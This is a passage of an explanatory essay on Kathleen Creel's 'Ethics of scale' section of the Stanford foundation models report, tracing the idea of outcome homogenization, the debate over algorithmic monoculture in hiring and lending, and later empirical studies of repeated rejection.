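# Kathleen Creel and the Ethics of Scale in "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"

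## What the report says and which part Creel wrote

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once on broad data and that they or others can then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report of about 200 pages by more than 100 people at Stanford University. Their examples were Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. The philosopher Kathleen Creel is the first-named author of the report's "Ethics of scale" section. Creel and eight co-authors warn there that when many decision-makers rely on one model, the same people may repeatedly receive the same bad decision.

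Developers usually train a foundation model by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. BERT's task was to guess a missing word from the words around it. This technique and the neural networks underneath it were not new in 2021, but faster chips, a network design called the Transformer that makes good use of them, and far more data had allowed developers to apply them at a much larger scale. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and it could do many tasks passably from just a description in plain words.

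Writing such a description, or prompt, is one way to adapt a foundation model. Another is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues the training on examples of one task. The report calls the result of either method an "adapted derivative." A finished product usually includes other parts too, such as rules that restrict the output, a filter for toxic text, or a check of the answers against trusted documents, so a flaw in the foundation model does not always reach the user. Bommasani and colleagues count five stages (data creation, curation, training, adaptation and deployment) and point out that a different organization may be in charge of each.

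### The making of the report and Creel's part in it

The report began with an informal group of students, faculty and researchers that formed at Stanford in March 2021. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, conceived the report and its structure. He and the doctoral student Rishi Bommasani led the writing, but the people who worked on each topic did most of it. Each of the 26 sections lists its own authors. The group also led to a standing institution, the Center for Research on Foundation Models. According to Stanford HAI's announcement of 18 August 2021, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)*, the center brought together more than 175 researchers from over ten departments.

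Creel was then about halfway through a two-year postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford. According to her curriculum vitae, she had studied computer science and philosophy, worked as a software engineer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and earned a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh in 2020. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Outgoing Postdoc Spotlight*, she was the first to hold the fellowship, and part of the job was to bring ethical questions into Stanford's computer science courses.

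Creel is the first of nine authors listed for "Ethics of scale" (section 5.6), ahead of Dallas Card, Rose Wang, Isabelle Levent, Alex Tamkin, Armin Thomas, Lauren Gillespie, Bommasani and Rob Reich. Creel is not listed for "Inequity and fairness" (section 5.1), which Bommasani wrote with Fereshte Khani, Esin Durmus, Faisal Ladhak and Dan Jurafsky. The first author has usually done most of the work, and there is other evidence that Creel did so for the passage on homogenization. The agenda of the center's launch workshop (Stanford CRFM, 2021) lists a ten-minute talk by Creel on 24 August titled "Homogenization and the Ethics of Scale". Creel had also been giving talks on "The Algorithmic Leviathan", an article written with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, since June 2020, nine months before the Stanford group existed. Section 5.6 cites that article for its concept of homogenization.

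So it is reasonable to credit Creel with bringing that concept to the report, but not with writing particular sentences. Bommasani and colleagues note that many discussions crossed sections, that sections generally had more contributors than named authors, and that not every author holds every view in the report. Reich, a political scientist who directed Stanford's ethics center, could also have written some of the philosophical passages. Creel lists the report under non-reviewed articles. More than thirty people, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher David Chalmers, gave the authors feedback, but that is a looser check than formal peer review.

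### Two senses of "homogenization"

"Homogenization" has one meaning in the report's introduction and another in "Ethics of scale". In the introduction, Bommasani and colleagues use it to describe how AI methods have become more uniform. In the 1990s, machine learning let developers use a single generic learning algorithm for a wide range of applications. From about 2010, deep learning let them use the same network architecture for many purposes. With foundation models, they began to share the model itself. By 2021, researchers were adapting almost all of the leading language systems from a handful of models such as BERT and its relatives.

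Bommasani and Liang (2021) explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a post published two months after the report, that a field with only a few base models can concentrate on making them robust and less biased, which benefits every application built on them. They also called these models "singular points of failure". Emergence, the report's term for behavior that arises in training without anyone having designed it, increases the danger. Developers do not fully know what a foundation model can do or where it will fail, and anyone who builds on it inherits its unknown flaws along with its strengths.

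In "Ethics of scale", Creel and her co-authors start from "algorithmic monoculture", a term from the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. They write that monoculture could expose individuals to "consistent and arbitrary rejection", or to systems that repeatedly misclassify or mistreat them. They call this ill-treatment homogenization. "Outcome homogenization" would be a clearer name, because the same person or group gets the same bad result from many systems.

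Creel later explained the idea using the example of résumé screening. Companies that screen by machine typically have an algorithm discard 90 to 95 percent of résumés before a human sees the rest, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. If the algorithms make some systemic mistake, Creel said, "the same individual people could be rejected for many different jobs". Ten employers using unrelated tools will tend to make mistakes about different applicants, but if they share one tool, a single flaw can shut the same applicant out of all ten jobs. In Stanford HAI's *Kathleen Creel* (2022), a profile from the end of the fellowship, she called concentrating risk on the same people in this way "deeply unfair". She was still working with computer scientists and a labor economist to find out whether it happened more often than it would by chance.

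Homogenization of methods among engineers was easy to observe in 2021. It may cause outcome homogenization but need not, because two companies can adapt the same model so differently that their products fail different people. Outcome homogenization can also happen without it, because models that different teams build separately can make the same errors if the teams use the same data. The spread of BERT, described in the introduction, therefore did not prove that employers and lenders were already turning away the same people everywhere. In "Ethics of scale", the nine authors word their claim about outcome homogenization as a possibility.

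### How defects could spread

If many organizations take one model and adapt it only slightly, they all inherit its weaknesses and idiosyncrasies. Creel and her co-authors compare this to a manufacturing fault in a part that goes into many cars or airplanes. The comparison is only partly apt because, as they point out, engineers know what an airplane part is for, whereas a foundation model has no set task when its developers train it, and its inner workings are hard to interpret. Its faults are therefore hard to predict. They conclude that developers of foundation models bear a heavier duty of care than developers of ordinary models.

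Outcome homogenization can harm people who don't belong to any familiar social group. A model may do badly on any slice of the data, and until developers have better tools for finding such slices, it might consistently fail the people in them. This is the biggest difference from the concern in "Inequity and fairness", where Bommasani and the four co-authors focus mainly on injustice that compounds historical discrimination. Outcome homogenization can take that form too, but it can also affect someone who just has an unusual career history or formats a résumé in an odd way.

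Shared training data can also lead different models to make the same mistakes. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, became a standard resource in computer vision because labeling images is so laborious. Models trained on it often relied on the same shortcuts, such as taking green grass in the background as a sign that the picture shows a cow. Foundation models handle many kinds of unfamiliar data better than earlier models did, but Creel and the co-authors report that they have been no less likely to pick up false cues of this sort. Many developers also train on public internet text because it is convenient. However, Creel and the co-authors note that proprietary data outweighs public data in many commercial models. This counts against their argument, because companies with different private data might end up with models that make different mistakes.

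The remaining concern is cultural. A model used across many fields could spread one implicit point of view, often that of a socially dominant group. For example, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued that BERT's default measure of how similar two expressions are in meaning is Anglocentric. Such a measure could do harm if developers carried it into every setting where they use the model. This harm is different in kind from a string of rejections, because a single perspective can crowd out others without anyone being turned down for a job.

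None of these examples traces what happens to one person across two deployed systems. The cow on the grass shows that separate models can share an error, and the BERT finding concerns the inside of one model. The examples make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show whether or how often it produces repeated exclusion. The nine authors acknowledge this and call for more research on how far similar data leads to similar correlations inside foundation models, and how far those correlations cause uniform failures after adaptation. An adapter can also impose constraints that remove a bad behavior.

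They also write that "homogenization is not inevitable". Developers can widen the range of perspectives in their data. Sheng and colleagues (2021) found that dialogue systems score differently on measures of social bias when they adopt the "personas" of different demographic groups, so a varied set of personas might also produce a wider range of answers. That seems a better remedy for the cultural problem than for the exclusion of individuals, because an applicant whom every employer's software rejects gains little from a chatbot that can adopt different personas.

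### From a bias in the model to a harm in use

"Inequity and fairness" explains how a defect in a foundation model reaches people. Bommasani and the four co-authors distinguish intrinsic bias from extrinsic harm. An intrinsic bias is a property of the foundation model itself, which may stereotype a group of people, leave them out, or give one group's outlook too much weight. Researchers can measure such a bias directly in the model, but it stays latent until someone adapts the model and uses it. Extrinsic harm is what people experience in a specific application, such as a demeaning search result, abuse from a chatbot, or a service that works worse for them than for others.

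Koenecke and colleagues (2020) discussed what happens if speakers of African American English cannot rely on speech recognition. Suppose developers train a speech model on too few recordings of these speakers. The resulting gap in what the model has learned is an intrinsic bias, and so far it has hurt nobody. Then one company builds a voice assistant on the model, and it does not understand some customers. If another company uses the model to conduct job interviews, the same people may lose a chance of work, and if a court uses it for transcripts, the record may garble their testimony. All three extrinsic harms come from the same gap, and a chain like this could lead to outcome homogenization, though this example is hypothetical.

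If a witness complains about the transcript, the fault may lie in the original recordings, in the data that the transcription company used for fine-tuning, or in the company's decision to compress the model to save money, since compression appears to amplify bias. The report calls finding the origin of such a fault source tracing, and says that doing it reliably will need new research on causality and on the influence of particular training data. At the time, there was also no widely adopted framework for deciding what the witness was owed or who owed it. Even if the transcription company accepted the complaint, it had no established way to pass it on to the developer of the foundation model, and that developer cannot tell whether a repair has worked without looking at the downstream applications.

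Bommasani and his co-authors expect the foundation model to determine many of the harms, because adaptation generally changes it only lightly. But in the same section, they ask for research into how intrinsic biases relate to extrinsic harms. If that relationship turns out to be weak, sharing a foundation model gives less reason to expect the same people to be harmed in every application. The report also describes existing technical methods for measuring or reducing intrinsic bias as brittle or ineffectual, so leaving the whole problem to the foundation model's developer is risky.

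### Power, reporting and release

In the revised text of July 2022, "Ethics of scale" is nine pages long, and fewer than two of them cover homogenization. Much of the rest is about who controls foundation models and what they owe to everyone else. In 2021 only a few institutions could afford to train the largest models. Creel and the co-authors reasoned that if size proved decisive, a few firms might come to dominate the field, as they do in chip-making and defense. Those firms would have a motive to collect as much data as possible, and they might write their licenses so that every adapted model sent data back to them. Government agencies that bought such systems could hand decisions over to private suppliers, which would make those decisions harder for citizens to contest. The authors saw grassroots groups such as EleutherAI and Masakhane as a partial counterweight.

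Several of their proposals address the problem of tracing harms. People who adapted a foundation model and found a bias had no automatic way to tell its developer. Each might assume the bias was specific to their own application, but a developer who received twenty similar reports could recognize that it came from the model. The authors therefore want reporting channels, with complaints publicly visible as they are on open software projects, and labels on adapted models that name the foundation model and training data used to make them. They add that tracing a harm will change little without a way to assign responsibility and obtain a remedy.

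For the most consequential uses, they go beyond voluntary norms and recommend legal standards that would require adapted models to "provably exhibit certain properties". They name hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and government services as likely areas, subject to democratic decision. They do not specify the properties. A limit on outcome homogenization would be hard to write into rules that test one product at a time, because each employer's system might pass its own test even if every system rejected the same applicants.

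The report discusses the release of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in stages during 2019 to gain time for testing. It favors staged release with independent audits but objects to developers choosing who gets early access. A developer can favor friendly testers, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors could choose the testers instead.

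They also argue that releasing models does more good than harm. Release lets more people audit a model and adapt it, for example to languages that commercial providers neglect. The gravest misuse, such as a large disinformation campaign, would come from actors who could probably build a similar model anyway, so withholding a model does little to stop them. The authors judge that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining harms, which are spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests by people who could not build their own model. The weak point is the premise about capable actors. A few pages earlier, they write that only a few organizations have the resources to train the largest models, so some groups may be able to run a serious campaign but not train a model. Release also invites more people to build on the same model, so it may increase the uniformity that the section warns against at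 the start, although it also makes faults easier to find.

The last substantive part is about when not to build a model. The authors write that technology is "not like gravity", because people choose what to make. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, they argue that building a bad model bears on a person's integrity, even if someone else would build it anyway and probably do it worse. Comparing outcomes leaves this out. They concede that individual refusal has limits. Once one company builds an ethically dubious model, its competitors are at a disadvantage if they hold back, so the decision has to be partly collective. Medicine has oaths, drug regulators and ethics review boards for this purpose, and in the authors' view AI had little comparable.

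## Creel's argument about arbitrary decisions and its critics

The warning about arbitrary rejection in "Ethics of scale" rests on *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel's article with Deborah Hellman (Creel and Hellman 2022). They argue that one employer's arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, but that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when many employers exclude the same person. They posted a draft in February 2021, six months before the Stanford report came out (Creel and Hellman 2021).

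They start from the fact that human decision-makers have different quirks. One hiring manager might interview only people who wear purple shoelaces, another only people who enjoy puns, and an applicant rejected by one can try the next. Software can replace thousands of these managers with a single set of criteria, some of them just as arbitrary. The article notes that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening vendor, HireVue.

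### What "arbitrary" means

People who call a decision arbitrary may mean that they could not have predicted it. If an employer advertises certain qualifications and then judges by others, applicants who relied on the advertisement may have a grievance. Creel and Hellman are not sure that they do, since an employer can learn during interviews that the job needs something else. Any such grievance would be about a broken promise and would not give applicants a general right to predictable employers.

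"Arbitrary" can also mean unconstrained by rules. This sense hardly fits an algorithm, which follows rules by definition. Applicants may still find the rules impossible to understand, and US law requires lenders to explain why they refuse a loan. But such laws have other purposes, such as letting a borrower correct a false record of bankruptcy or helping to expose a lender who is using race.

The remaining sense of "arbitrary" is "unreasonable", and a reason has to serve someone's aims. If a lender's reasons had to serve the public or the borrower, the lender would already owe them something, and failing to provide it would be the wrong, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. Creel and Hellman therefore judge reasons by the decider's own aims. A lender decides arbitrarily when its method is ill-suited to its own goal, such as making a profit. One mistake does not make a method arbitrary,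 because every method produces some. The borrower would have to show that the evidence favored another method across all the cases.

Put this way, the complaint is strange because the borrower claims that the lender has a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. A lender should consider other people's interests, but it does not wrong them just by being bad at making money.

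It doesn't help to say that employers should treat like cases alike, either. Suppose a company wants the best widget makers, and its algorithm picks Jane but passes over Joe, who is just as skilled. Jane and Joe are alike only relative to the company's purpose, so the objection amounts to saying that the algorithm serves that purpose badly. Racial discrimination does wrong people, but for a different reason. It is wrong even when it is efficient, as it can be when race correlates with something the employer wants.

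The argument is persuasive for private employers and lenders, who mostly choose their own goals. Creel and Hellman limit it to areas where nothing prescribes the criteria, and they accept that other rights make arbitrariness matter in criminal justice. A welfare office is probably closer to a court than to a bank, because the law determines who qualifies. "Ethics of scale" covers government services as well as hiring and lending, so some of the arbitrary decisions it covers could be wrong even individually.

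### Why scale changes the answer

Machine learning produces quirks through overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. One program for diagnosing pneumonia did well in the hospital where it was trained because it had learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. Similarly, if the few Williams College graduates in a lender's data happened to default, a model could learn to refuse everyone who went there.

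Creel and Hellman would like the state to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating hiring or lending, but they doubt this is enough. Good data is expensive, so rival firms often train their models on the same data, and the models pick up the same quirks. Models trained on ImageNet, for example, mistook a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. In medicine, developers of deep learning systems have disproportionately used data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

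A person excluded by one flawed method can go elsewhere, but if every method has the same flaw, that person may lose access to a whole area of life, such as work or credit. Creel and Hellman say that fully arguing why this is bad would take an article or a book. They instead point out that it is objectionable under very different moral theories, including those based on people's capabilities, their autonomy, the position of the worst off or relations of domination. The harm grows with the share of opportunities closed and their importance.

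Excluding somebody from nearly all jobs is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary method has none, since it does not even serve the company that uses it. A rational method has a weak one, since it helps the company, but that benefit may not outweigh the harm. Arbitrariness therefore matters only indirectly. The problem to fix is the repetition, which would remain for anyone that more accurate software still misjudged.

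### Drawing a model at random

Employers cannot pick out the wrongly rejected applicants, because software that could identify them would not have rejected them. Creel and Hellman propose spreading the errors across different people instead. Often several models are equally good overall but make mistakes about different people. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are qualified. One model's only mistake is rejecting Juan, and another's is rejecting Alice. The article gives the accuracy of each as 99.99 percent, but one mistake in 1,000 makes it 99.9 percent. The slip does not affect the argument, though the figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that rejected everybody would score 99 percent.

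Their remedy, taken from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2017), is to keep several good models and draw one at random for each decision. Suppose five employers all use the model that rejects Juan, so he has no chance with any of them. If each employer instead draws one of the two models at random, Juan faces a one in two chance of rejection each time, and the chance that all five reject him is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. Alice, whom all five would have accepted, now faces the same 1 in 32 risk. The employers still make one mistake each on average, but the expected number of qualified people whom all five reject falls from 1 to 1/16.

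The draws for different employers have to be independent. If a vendor drew once per applicant and sent the result to all five employers, Juan would have an even chance of being rejected by all of them. The models also have to disagree about him. If both learned the same quirk from the same data, a lottery between them would not help him, so Creel and Hellman's own argument about common data implies a limit to their remedy.

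Employers lose little or nothing if the models really are about equally good. Creel was still proposing "stochastic procedures" in December 2024, according to the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University (RuCCS, 2024). Her CV lists her as an adviser to AdeptID, a hiring startup that was implementing her research in its algorithm for recommending candidates.

### What the Stanford report took from the article

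In "Ethics of scale", Bommasani and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's article for the word "homogenization" and for the danger of "arbitrary exclusion". The section also makes the ImageNet argument, using cows on grass instead of the squirrel. It leaves out randomization and the thesis that arbitrariness is not in itself wrong. A reader who knows only the report would probably assume that the rejection is bad because it is arbitrary, which is the confusion Creel and Hellman wrote the article to clear up.

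"Inequity and fairness" cites the article for the "homogenization of perspectives" that may follow when a model amplifies majority voices. It takes the word "homogenization" from the article but applies it to a different problem, since the article is about who gets jobs and loans.

Both sections cite the article and draw on it. It is fair to infer that Creel herself introduced the idea of repeated individual exclusion, but the citations don't prove it. The overlap on ImageNet adds little support, because Creel and Hellman revised their draft until December 2021 and could have added the example after the report came out. We can only guess why the section omits randomization. Space may have been short, and the remedy may also have seemed a poor fit, since an employer can train several small screening models cheaply, but in 2021 few organizations could afford to train even one of the largest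 foundation models.

### Counting the jobs

Both sections also cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which is more about the quality of decisions than fairness to applicants. In its model, two firms hire one person each, and each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate public one. Sometimes each firm does best by choosing the public algorithm, even though the two would hire better people overall if both used their own. This is because two independent rankings of the candidates give more information than one. When both firms use the public ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next person on the same faulty list.

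Raghavan has since questioned much of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Hedden and Raghavan, both at MIT, go through the objections one by one and conclude that the one about exclusion fails.

Their main argument is that rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all, even if all use the same ranking, because the top candidate can take only one job and the next employer moves down the list. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whichever algorithms the employers use. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg made the same argument earlier, in 2024.

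If two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely, C has a one in three chance of getting no job, whether the firms share a ranking or each has its own. With a shared ranking, C gets no job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. With separate rankings, there are 36 combinations. The first firm passes over C in 24 of them, and the second firm prefers the other remaining candidate in half of those, so C gets no job in 12 of the 36.

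Hedden and Raghavan say much the same about groups. One biased algorithm could leave a whole group jobless, but so could 90 separate algorithms that don't all share the bias, because people can lose out without coming last anywhere. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different favorite. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one makes the exclusion of a whole group certain. If none is that biased, sharing one rules out such exclusion, while separate algorithms could still produce it by accident. Neither assumption is obviously more realistic.

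The arithmetic is right, but it measures how many people are excluded, and Creel and Hellman were worried about Juan. Suppose the five employers have one job each and choose at random among the qualified people whom their software lets through and who are still free. Five of the ten get jobs whichever model each employer uses. If all five employers use the model that rejects Juan, he has no chance of a job and each of the other nine has a 56 percent chance. If each employer picks at random between the two models, Juan and Alice have about a 32 percent chance each and the other eight have 55 percent each. About three quarters of Juan's gain comes at Alice's expense, and the rest at the expense of the other eight.

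Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires spreading chances like this. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates differ in merit. That is true of most applicant pools, but in Creel and Hellman's example nothing separates Juan from Alice except which model the employers happen to use, so Broome's principle would favor a lottery. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm can include some randomness, but this is hardly an objection to Creel and Hellman because they recommend it themselves.

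A shared algorithm might also leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can also keep excluding the same person. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job, and if both reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets none. This answer works less well when an algorithm's quirks penalize traits that people cannot easily change. Hedden and Raghavan themselves mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil told in 2016. One firm after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition.

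They find mixed effects on people's control over their own prospects. With separate algorithms, applicants can improve their chances by sending more applications, which mostly helps those who can afford to. With one algorithm, everybody has the same target, which may encourage people to work on their score instead of their skills.

### Lost information

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. In Peng and Garg's model, as the number of firms with separate algorithms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, because a good candidate needs just one firm to notice. This assumes that very large errors are rare. If they are common, hiring approaches random guessing. When firms share an algorithm, adding more firms does not correct its mistakes.

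It can also stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a platform may stop showing it, and nobody finds out that the person was good. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple model in which people choose between two options and always take the one that looks better so far. In that model, given enough time, a population that pools all its information is more likely to misjudge which option is better than one split into separate groups.

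They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst. Creel and Hellman also use the word "ensemble", but they mean a set of models from which an employer draws one, rather than an average of them all. For Juan and Alice, averaging would work better than drawing one model. They each pass one of the two models, the other eight qualified people pass both, and the unqualified people pass neither, so an employer shortlisting ten people would choose exactly the qualified ones. But an average is still one fixed ranking, so every employer that uses it would misjudge the same people.

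Hedden and Raghavan admit that ensembles may not be practical, because someone would have to collect all the information that separate firms now gather. They rely partly on competition, since a firm gains an advantage if it finds good people whom the common algorithm misses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports them somewhat. It bounds the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both results concern totals, though, and a market can do well overall even if Juan never gets an interview.

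### What the excluded could object to

The 2022 article left open why systemic exclusion is wrong. Creel has since worked on an answer in a manuscript, "Algorithmic monoculture and systemic exclusion", which Hedden and Raghavan describe and quote. It draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles allowing it. Creel argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the system, provided that a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to randomize. In the abstract of a March 2025 talk, published by MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she asked whether the unfairness depends on a correlation with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues in the manuscript that the harm cannot be reduced to discrimination.

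Creel considers an applicant excluded when no human ever considers the application. In her sense, an applicant has a chance at a job if their score "guarantees that the candidate will receive human consideration". Hedden and Raghavan object that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They also think that human consideration is worth little to someone who does not get the job. It may bring some encouragement and a practice interview, but often it brings neither.

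Whether randomizing meets Creel's condition depends on this disagreement. If exclusion means that nobody reads your application, randomizing clearly reduces it, as in the case of the five employers. If exclusion means having no job, randomizing only changes who is excluded in a single round of hiring. Creel could still say that Juan's complaint under the shared model is stronger than Alice's under the lottery, because having no chance is worse than having a 32 percent chance. That seems a better basis for her view than the value of having a human read one's résumé. This argument still assumes that the models are about equally good, because otherwise employers and better-qualified applicants would also have complaints.

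Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on a fixed number of jobs, and their models assume that candidates apply everywhere and that firms fill every post. They acknowledge that real candidates do not apply to every firm and that searches can fail when firms pursue the same people. They also study a limiting case in which every firm ranks all candidates in the same order. The actual market is less uniform, although *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that many employers use algorithms from the same few vendors. Hedden told Zewe (*The effects of an "algorithmic monoculture" depend on the details*, 2026) that it is hard to say in the abstract whether monoculture would be bad.

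Shomik Jain, Vinith Suriyakumar, Creel and Ashia Wilson (2024) proposed "algorithmic pluralism", which concerns how opportunities are structured across society rather than single decisions. They argue that people need a plurality of opportunities to shape their own lives. They also suggest that employers should sometimes choose people from groups without a proven track record instead of strictly following algorithmic rankings.

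The fixed-jobs argument does not apply to every concern in the Stanford report. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans and college places, whose supply is roughly fixed, but concede that it fails for film awards, because every jury could honor the same actor. The argument also fails for speech recognition. If several products built on one model all fail to understand the same speaker, nobody else gets better service as a result, so separate models could reduce the number of people who have no working product.

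## What later studies measured

Creel, Bommasani, Liang and other researchers later tested the prediction made in "Ethics of scale." The prediction contains two claims. The same people may fail repeatedly because many employers share a vendor or an algorithm, or because many products are built on the same foundation model. Evidence about vendors does not show whether foundation models have this effect, since a vendor's customers may share much more than a base model, such as an applicant's stored test results.

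### Measuring repeated failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compared how often every system fails the same person with the independence baseline, which is the rate to expect if the systems had no link to each other. Their measure of outcome homogenization is the ratio of the two:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the share of people whom system 1 fails, and so on. Suppose three systems each fail 10 percent of people. If their failures are unrelated, all three should fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of people, or 10 in 10,000. If all three fail 50 people instead, H is 5. If they fail the same people every time, all three fail 1,000 people and H is 100. In the experiments a failure is a wrong answer, but the formula also works for rejections, where there may be no agreed right answer.

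Dividing by the baseline is useful because inaccurate systems share many failures by chance. But a value above 1 does not prove that the systems have anything in common. Suppose half of the people are easy cases that no system gets wrong, and half are hard cases that each system gets wrong 20 percent of the time. Each system then fails 10 percent of people overall, so the baseline for three systems all failing the same person is 0.1 percent. But all three fail 0.8 percent of the hard cases, which is 0.4 percent of everybody, so H is 4 even though the systems are separate. The 2022 experiments on shared data largely avoid this problem because the researchers kept the people and tasks the same and changed only what the models shared, which most later studies could not do.

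### Shared data and shared foundation models

To test the effect of sharing training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained small models on standard datasets, including records of 1,000 German credit contracts and US Census data on 3.6 million people. With the census data, three separate models predicted whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either all from the same people or each from a different random sample of the same size.

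The error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but outcomes were generally more homogeneous when the models shared their data. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the training sets grew, because two large random samples of one population are almost alike. This supports the report's prediction about shared data, at least for simple models. The experiment did not measure how much companies would gain from collecting substantially different data, since both conditions drew on the same population. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals. In the census data, the group measure stayed close to 1, so an audit by race would have missed most of the repeated failures.

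The results for foundation models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues expected that the more of a foundation model the final systems shared, the more homogeneous their outcomes would be. They tested this on photographs of celebrities with two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces. Some models used CLIP unchanged, with only a simple classifier on top. Others started from CLIP and fine-tuned it, and the rest learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Contrary to this prediction, the models without CLIP had the most homogeneous outcomes. The researchers guess that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from doing so.

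Among the models that used CLIP, leaving it unchanged gave more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning it. The same was true of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on four text classification tasks. However, a method that leaves 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged gave outcomes about as homogeneous as full fine-tuning, which changes all of them, so the number of shared parameters explains little of the difference in homogeneity. The text experiment also didn't test any models built without a foundation model, and because its datasets contained different texts, the researchers could compare outcomes only for groups (by gender), not for individuals.

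The paper gives fairly good evidence that data sharing and the adaptation method both matter, but no clear evidence that sharing a foundation model is worse than not using one. Later authors do not always distinguish these claims. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), for example, cites the paper as evidence that adopting the same foundation model makes systemic exclusion worse.

### Commercial systems

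*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Creel, examined commercial services for recognizing spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of texts. It compared three services per task from 2020 to 2022, using eleven datasets. In every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent, so independent errors would have produced a joint failure rate of 2.7 percent. The actual rate was 12.9 percent. When one service improved, on average only 10 percent of the improvement was on cases that both of the others got wrong, although these made up 27 percent of the cases it could have fixed.

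The most likely alternative explanation is that some cases are just hard. Toups and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the examples would have to be around 3.5 times as hard as average to account for the pattern, which they consider extreme. But they also compared two dermatologists with two skin-lesion models on 656 images, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors overlapped only as much as independent errors would. That suggests difficulty explains a good part of the overlap, at least in dermatology. The researchers could not test whether shared components explain the rest, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their systems.

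### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues, is the closest anyone has come to observing what Creel described. It covers 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications and provided the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

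Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scores every applicant, and those below 0.5 are labeled "do not recommend". About 42 percent of applications get this label. The study treats it as a rejection, because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and recruiters are unlikely to look at those with the label.

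Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If every position had a rejection rate of 42 percent and the decisions were unrelated, the figure would be about 3 percent. The study's more careful baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was above it for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation. This is the study's headline figure, but it describes only about 21 people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

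The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. An applicant scored twice by the same model gets the same score both times, but this happened to very few applicants. Most of the repeated rejections came from different models scoring the same game results, because pymetrics keeps an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. One bad session therefore counts in every pymetrics application the person makes for most of a year. If ten employers each used a separate test, the applicant would at least have ten chances to do well.

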